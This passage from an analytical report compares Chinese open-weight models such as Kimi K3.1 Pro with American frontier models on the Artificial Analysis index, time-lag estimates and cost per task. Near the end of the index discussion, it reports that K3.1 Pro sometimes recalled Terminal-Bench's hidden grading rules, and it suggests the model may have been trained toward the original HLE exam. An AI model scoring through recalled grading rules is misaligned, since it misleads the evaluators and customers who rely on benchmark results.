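The shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index also depends on the absence of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. If it had scored about as well as Fable 5 on the index, an American model would have been ahead of K3's level since April 7, and K3's lag would have been at least 3.3 months. Including Mythos Preview doesn't change the lag on the ECI, because other American models had already passed K3's level by then.

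### How a revised index changed the gap

American developers soon released stronger models. By August 6, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 63 points. Artificial Analysis then changed the index several times. On September 4, it removed GPQA Diamond because the leading models' scores were too close to the maximum, and it doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40% to make the index harder to game. Three days later, it switched to a new edition of Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, and replaced another agent test.

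K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44 in October because Artificial Analysis had added mostly harder tests to its index. The model was the same, and the fall doesn't mean that its earlier score was inflated. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score had dropped from 52 in the spring to 44 by July for the same reason. Scores from different versions of the index therefore can't be compared.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. It scored 55 on the index, placing fourth, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that it beat Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53, and that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before.

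Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro scored 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 without any change in either model. Version 5 weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, at a quarter each. Four of its nine tests account for nearly all of the new gap. K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score in the table comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

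| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Index points lost by K3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

K3.1 Pro lost about 11.5 points in total on these tests. On the other five, which make up half of the index, the two models scored about the same overall. All four tests in the table were new to the index or had just been revised.

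杨, writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews, links the wider gap to the replacement of public questions with private ones and to the greater weight on realistic agent tasks. Private tests explain only part of it. Artificial Analysis says that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers. FrontierCode, CritPt v2, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience make up 55% of the index, and the last two have long had private questions. The remaining 5% is too small to include Terminal-Bench-Science or HLE-Diamond. Those two tests lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 6.9 points, compared with 4.7 for FrontierCode and CritPt v2. K3 also finished second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase in July, so Kimi models don't do badly on every private test.

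A weakness in science is a simpler explanation for much of the gap, and Moonshot's own figures had already shown it. In the company's launch comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on an early version of Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The previous version of the index had no such test.

The change on HLE is harder to explain. K3.1 Pro scored 52% on the original exam and 37% on HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, while Opus 5.5 rose from 61% to 68%. Greater difficulty alone can't explain both changes. The new mix of questions may suit Opus better, or K3.1 Pro may have benefited from training aimed at the original exam. Testing both models separately on the questions kept in HLE-Diamond and on those left out would help distinguish these explanations.

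K3.1 Pro's best result also calls for some caution, because the model sometimes recalled the benchmark's hidden grading rules. It led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, up from 13% for K3. The benchmark makes up 10% of version 5 of the index, so even a 14-point gain from recall would have raised the index score by only 1.4 points.

### The gap as of December 2026

Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro's weights, and it remains the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. It trails the best closed models there by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of December 3. Amazon's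 Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Between those dates, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result as 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

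| Published in 2026 | Model | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| September | Open-weight models | METR time horizons | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Time to match earlier closed models | 3.1 | Raschka |

The rows don't form a trend, because they are based on different tests, rules and models. In December, the strongest Chinese model was probably three to five months behind the American leaders on broad measures. It was level with them on some coding and office work, but much further behind in science and on difficult knowledge questions.

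As of early December, there appears to be no official ECI score for K3 and no CAISI report on it that covers more than cybersecurity. These results could have settled part of the dispute. A full CAISI evaluation would be especially useful because it could use the same tests as the reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Some of the doubts came from China. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that Chinese officials embraced K3 as evidence of indigenous innovation, while some Chinese developers and technology commentators were "far less convinced". Researchers at a Shanghai group helped document K3.1 Pro's recall of hidden test rules. K3.1 Pro also trailed Gemini 4 Argon by 12 points in the November edition of SuperCLUE, the Chinese-language ranking. The skepticism about Kimi's scores therefore can't be attributed only to American evaluators or to tests in English.

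### Coding, price and the needs of users

For many customers, a model's rank in advanced mathematics or physics matters less than whether it can do their work at a reasonable price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By this standard, Artificial Analysis's heavy weighting of agents and coding in its July index was an advantage. Even scaling01, who prefers the ECI for comparing countries, considers the Artificial Analysis index a good measure of everyday usefulness.

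K3's price strengthened the argument. Running it on the July index cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $2.75 for Fable 5, which scored only 3 points higher than K3. Axios argued that companies and governments might prefer a model that was close to the frontier, 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8 and available to run in-house.

However, K3's saving depended on the task and the model it was compared with. Sol cost $1.04 per task, ten cents more than K3, and scored 2 points higher. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that on the long office projects in AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

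By October, competition on price had become tougher. K3.1 Pro's token prices were a third lower than K3's and half those of Opus 5.5, but they only matched those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On version 5 of the index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task, while K3.1 Pro scored 46. K3.1 Pro had cost $2.11 per task on the previous version, which had different tests.

K3.1 Pro can still be the better choice for some jobs. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, it beat Opus 5.5 by 73% to 70% on automating business software and by 31% to 26% on questions about long documents. Companies can also run K3.1 Pro on their own servers and adapt it, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow with their leading models. It is a much weaker choice for scientific computing, where both Moonshot's and Artificial Analysis's tests put it about 25 points behind Opus 5.5.
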